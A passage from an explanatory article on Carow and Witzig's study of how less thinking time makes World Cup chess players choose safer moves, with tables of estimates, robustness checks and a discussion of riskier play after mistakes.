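To measure the risk of a move, the researchers take the opponent's five best replies according to Stockfish, searching to a depth of 15 half-moves, and leave out any that are more than 300 centipawns worse than the best one. The network then estimates how difficult the position after each reply is for the player who made the move. Like the strategic risk defined earlier, the risk is a variance over the replies, but it is the variance of these difficulty estimates instead of the expected score, and all the replies count equally.

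Carow and Witzig illustrate the measure with a game between Brkic and Barrientos from the 2021 World Cup. The players had castled on opposite sides, and White had just pushed a pawn to a6 to weaken the black king's defences. Barrientos, playing Black, was 77 centipawns behind. He answered with the pawn move b6, Stockfish's fifth choice, although the pawn move f4 would have started a counterattack.

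| | b6 (played) | f4 (Stockfish's choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Centipawn loss | 115 | 0 |
| Variance of difficulty | 23 | 445 |
| Standard deviation (centipawns) | 4.8 | 21.1 |
| Highest difficulty after the five replies | 49 | 62 |

By this measure b6 is much the safer move, because Black's next decision is about equally hard whatever White plays. The difficulties after White's five replies have a variance of 23 and a maximum of 49, so the lowest must be above 30. After f4, by the same reasoning, at least one of the five replies leaves Black with a difficulty below 20. The safer move therefore protected Black from the hardest position but gave up the chance of an easy one.

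The spread after f4 is unusually large. In the tournament's slow games, a typical move had a standard deviation of about 3 centipawns.

### Tiebreaks and the clock

A World Cup match begins with two slow games, in which each player gets 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. If the match is tied, the players continue with two 25-minute games, then two 10-minute games, then two 5-minute games, until one of them leads. A final game with special rules decides any match that is still tied. Of the 908 matches in the six tournaments from 2013 to 2023, 390 went beyond the slow games.

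The sample contains 162,024 half-moves, about 60% of them from slow games. The players' average rating was 2674. Carow and Witzig used only the first 80 half-moves of each game, because players in the slow games get another 30 minutes after that. They also removed forced moves and obvious ones, such as simple recaptures, since these involve no real choice.

The tournament's rules set the starting time, so players can't shorten it by thinking too long. The researchers therefore replaced the time a player actually had left with the time predicted from the starting time and the number of moves played. Economists call this an instrumental-variable method. It removes differences in remaining time that come from how a particular player used their time in that game.

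They also compared each move only with other moves by the same player in the same game. This removes the effects of everything that stays constant during a game, including the opening, the opponent's strength and the player's temperament. But it also removes any overall difference between slow and fast games, so the estimate comes from how risk changes as a game goes on. By move 40, a player's remaining time has fallen by about 80 minutes in a slow game and by about 22 in a 25-minute game. If less time leads to safer moves, risk should fall more, or rise less, over the slow game.

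Finally, they adjusted for the number of moves played, the engine's score, the difficulty of the position and the average risk of the other good moves. The last adjustment matters most for interpreting the results, since a player may make a risky move only because the position offers no safe one.

#### Why the simple comparison points the other way

The table shows how the estimated effect of having one minute less changes as the comparison becomes stricter.

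| Comparison | Change in variance with one minute less |
|---|---|
| All moves | +0.36% |
| Moves by the same player in the same game | +0.46% |
| The same, adjusted for move number and position | +0.08% |
| The same, using starting time in place of the player's own use of time | −0.12% |

In the unadjusted data, players seem to take more risk as their time runs out. Most of that pattern disappears once the researchers compare similar positions at the same stage of the game. They attribute the rest to reverse causation. Risky moves take time to work out, and a player who has just made one is likely to make another, so having little time left is partly a result of earlier risks.

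Other evidence confirms that the time professionals spend on a move depends on the position. LMU's *Complex decisions* describes *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter's study of tournament games. Faster moves were better on average, even after the researchers controlled for complexity and time pressure. Players who have used little time may therefore have faced clearer decisions, which would make them a poor comparison for players who have used a lot.

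Evidence from the tiebreaks would still be misleading if players who took more or less risk were more likely to reach them. Carow and Witzig found no relationship between the average risk in a match's slow games and whether the match went to tiebreaks.

### A small shift towards safer moves

In the main estimate, one minute less on the clock lowers the variance by 0.12% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.04% to 0.20%). Over 40 moves, the clock falls about 59 minutes more in a slow game than in a 25-minute one, which corresponds to an extra drop in variance of about 7%. For a typical move, that would reduce the standard deviation from 3 centipawns to about 2.9.

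This calculation assumes that a minute matters as much to a player with an hour left as to one with three minutes left. In an alternative version based on proportional changes in time, halving the remaining time lowers the variance by about 9%. Cutting the time to a quarter would then lower the typical standard deviation of a player's chosen moves from 3 centipawns to about 2.8, a difference no player could notice in a single move.

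The typical variance was about 10% higher in the 25-minute tiebreak games than in the slow games, so the result also doesn't mean that tiebreak games are safer. But the alternatives available to the players were riskier by about the same amount.

The researchers repeated the analysis with different moves, players and definitions of risk:

| Version | Change in variance with one minute less |
|---|---|
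| Main estimate | −0.12% |
| Only moves with at least 30 seconds left | −0.11% |
| Without the first 20 half-moves | −0.17% |
| Only players rated 2750 or above | −0.22% |
| Three to seven replies instead of five | −0.11% to −0.14% |
| More weight on the opponent's better replies | −0.13% to −0.21% |
| Spread of engine scores instead of difficulty | −0.23% to −0.29% |
| Only games a player had to win | −0.30% |
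| Only games that were won or lost | −0.15% |
| Only drawn games | −0.03% (not significant) |
| Only tiebreak games | −0.20% (not significant) |

The effect has the same direction in every row, and the choice of five replies makes little difference. Leaving out the first 20 half-moves, which removes most memorised openings, makes the effect somewhat larger, so opening preparation is unlikely to explain it.

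The study provides only limited evidence about severe time pressure. For the tiebreak games alone, the estimate is so imprecise that having a minute less could lower the variance by 0.8% or raise it by 0.4%. Players made only about 1% of the moves in the full sample with less than 30 seconds left, and in the slow games they had an average of 57 minutes, so the study mainly compares having plenty of time with having somewhat less. In the clock-aware models, by contrast, play changed most when people had only seconds left.

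#### Games that a player has to win

A player who has lost the first of two games at a time control must win the second to stay in the tournament. In these games, the estimated effect of time was two and a half times as large as in the full sample. This estimate measures how strongly risk responds to time, not how much risk these players take overall, and needing a win gives them a reason to take risks whatever the clock shows. The estimate also rests on only 19,491 half-moves, and chance could account for much of the difference from the main result.

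The contrast between drawn and decided games is harder to interpret because the risks players take may affect whether a game is drawn. Sorting games by result could therefore create a difference unrelated to how players respond to the clock.

### Whether the players prefer safety

Carow and Witzig say that players under time pressure behave as if they became more averse to risk, but leave open why. They suggest two possible reasons, which would both produce the same moves. Players may want simpler decisions because they have less capacity to think each one through. Or they may like risk as much as before but know that they won't have time to deal with a difficult position later. The second reason involves budgeting time, and Russek and colleagues found that people, especially stronger players, tend to spend their time where thinking is most useful.

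A third possibility is that safe moves are easier to find. Barrientos may have seen f4 and rejected it as too dangerous, or he may never have considered it. If moves that lead to varied positions take longer to find or check, players with less time will choose them less often, whatever they think of risk. The researchers partly tested this by adjusting for the quality of the move played, which left the estimate at 0.12%, so weaker moves don't fully explain the safer play. But two equally good moves can take very different amounts of time to notice, and the study did not measure this.

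Clock-aware models could help test whether players short of time choose safe moves because those moves are easier to find. Researchers could use the models to look for positions in which a safe move and a risky move are equally popular when players have plenty of time, and equally quick to play. If players still shifted toward the safe move when short of time, its being easier to find would be a less convincing explanation.

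#### Fewer easy positions, but no fewer hard ones

When players had less time, they chose moves after which the lowest difficulty among the five replies was higher, by about 0.05% for each minute less. The highest difficulty did not change measurably.

The variance therefore falls because the easiest outcomes become harder, while the hardest stay the same. A player trying to avoid trouble should want to lower the highest difficulty, as Barrientos's move did, but the players' moves in general did not. This fits better with players overlooking moves that could have made their next decision easy than with players protecting themselves against the worst reply. "Safer" here therefore means that the difficulty is more predictable, though it may still be high.

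If the measure captured risk in the ordinary sense, games with riskier moves should end in fewer draws, but Carow and Witzig found no such relationship. Among decided games, the winners had taken more risk by this measure on average than the losers, but a player who is winning may have more opportunities to make moves it counts as risky. The measure does agree with experts' labels for openings. The variance was more than a quarter higher in games with openings labelled aggressive for both players than in games with openings labelled solid for both.

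#### Replies chosen by an engine

Nobody knows which replies a player considered, so the researchers use Stockfish's top five. Grandmasters usually choose one of these, and in the slow games they did so about 96% of the time. But they chose the best move 51% of the time and the fifth-best only 4%, so weighting all five equally gives far too much weight to the unlikely ones. The result held when the researchers gave better replies more weight, so equal weighting is a smaller problem than it first appears.

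A move's quality is still only a rough guide to whether an opponent will play it. A model such as Maia-3 could estimate the probability of each reply directly, although it is less accurate for players rated above about 2600, a group that includes many World Cup participants. Such models could also predict likely play several moves ahead. Carow and Witzig consider only the position after the opponent's next reply. They name this as a limitation and say that extending the measure would require a model of human play.

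The method suits professionals because a depth-limited engine plays at roughly their level. In a club game, Stockfish's five best replies could include several that neither player would think of. The study therefore doesn't show how amateurs respond to time pressure. Amateurs may also lack the experience to recognise which moves keep a position manageable.

#### Tiredness in long games

Because the estimate comes from changes during a game, anything else that makes risk-taking develop differently in slow and fast games could distort it. The most obvious candidate is tiredness, since forty moves in a slow game can take several hours and a tired player may choose simpler moves. Adjusting for move number removes the effect of tiredness that all games share at a given move, but not the effect of the extra tiredness in a slow game. Carow and Witzig acknowledge that their method assumes no such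 difference.

Strittmatter and colleagues found signs of fatigue in the later moves of professional games, so the assumption may not hold. If tired players simplify, risk would fall more over a slow game than over a fast one, which is the pattern the study attributes to the clock. The tiebreaks rule out the simplest form of reverse causation, but they don't isolate thinking time as completely as randomly assigned time limits would.

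### Riskier moves after a mistake

Carow and Witzig also compared moves made after a mistake with other moves by the same player in the same game. The variance of a player's next move was about 10% higher after a move that lost at least 50 centipawns, and about 11% higher after one that lost at least 100. By the main estimate, about 80 extra minutes on the clock would raise the variance by 10%. Holdaway and Vul had reported riskier play after blunders in online games, using a measure based on engine scores.

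The evidence that players take more risk in bad positions is weaker. When the researchers included only positions where neither side led by more than four or five pawns, players who were a pawn worse off chose moves with about 1% to 2% higher variance. In the full sample, and in positions where neither side led by more than two or three pawns, they could not distinguish the relationship from zero.

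They call the overall pattern "strategic loss aversion", after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and tend to take more risk when facing losses. A player who has just blundered might still treat the earlier position as the reference point and gamble to get back to it. This differs from loss aversion in the strict sense, which means that a loss weighs more heavily than an equal gain.

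These findings are only correlations, because the tiebreak rules don't determine who makes a mistake. Mistakes happen most often in difficult positions, and the position is usually still difficult one move later. The researchers adjust for difficulty and for the risk of the alternatives, but the network measures difficulty imprecisely, so some of the 10% may reflect the position rather than the player's reaction.

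The finding about bad positions also depends on how one measures risk. When Carow and Witzig used the spread of engine scores instead of difficulty, the relationship reversed, and players who were a pawn better off chose moves with about 5% higher variance. This may not reflect their attitude to risk. Regan points out in *Daniel Kahneman, 1934–2024* that inferior moves by the side that is behind push the score further from zero, where engine scores may vary more. When a player is ahead, the opponent's weaker replies would therefore widen the spread after any move the player chose.

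#### When complications are the better choice

A losing player can have good reasons to complicate the game even if they don't like risk. A complicated move can have a higher average result than a quiet one if opponents often miss the best reply, as with the invented gambit described earlier. Such a move may be the player's best practical chance even though an engine would rate it lower.

Players can also react emotionally. Anatolyev and Dagaev (2023), in a study of whether mistakes in chess lead to more mistakes, describe how realising an error can put a player on tilt mid-game. A player on tilt might choose a risky move without considering the opponent's replies. Researchers could distinguish tilt from a sensible gamble by checking whether the risky moves were good given how often opponents at that level find the best reply.

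In comparisons between whole games, difficult positions don't carry over, because each game starts afresh. *How Men and Women Respond to Failure* follows 3,523 titled players through 286,140 games in weekly 11-round tournaments. After a loss, men chose riskier openings, played less accurately and were more likely to quit the tournament, while women played as well as before or better. The men's lower accuracy fits tilt better than a well-judged gamble. But choosing an opening after losing a game is a different decision from choosing a move after a blunder, and a player starting a new game has no lost position to rescue.
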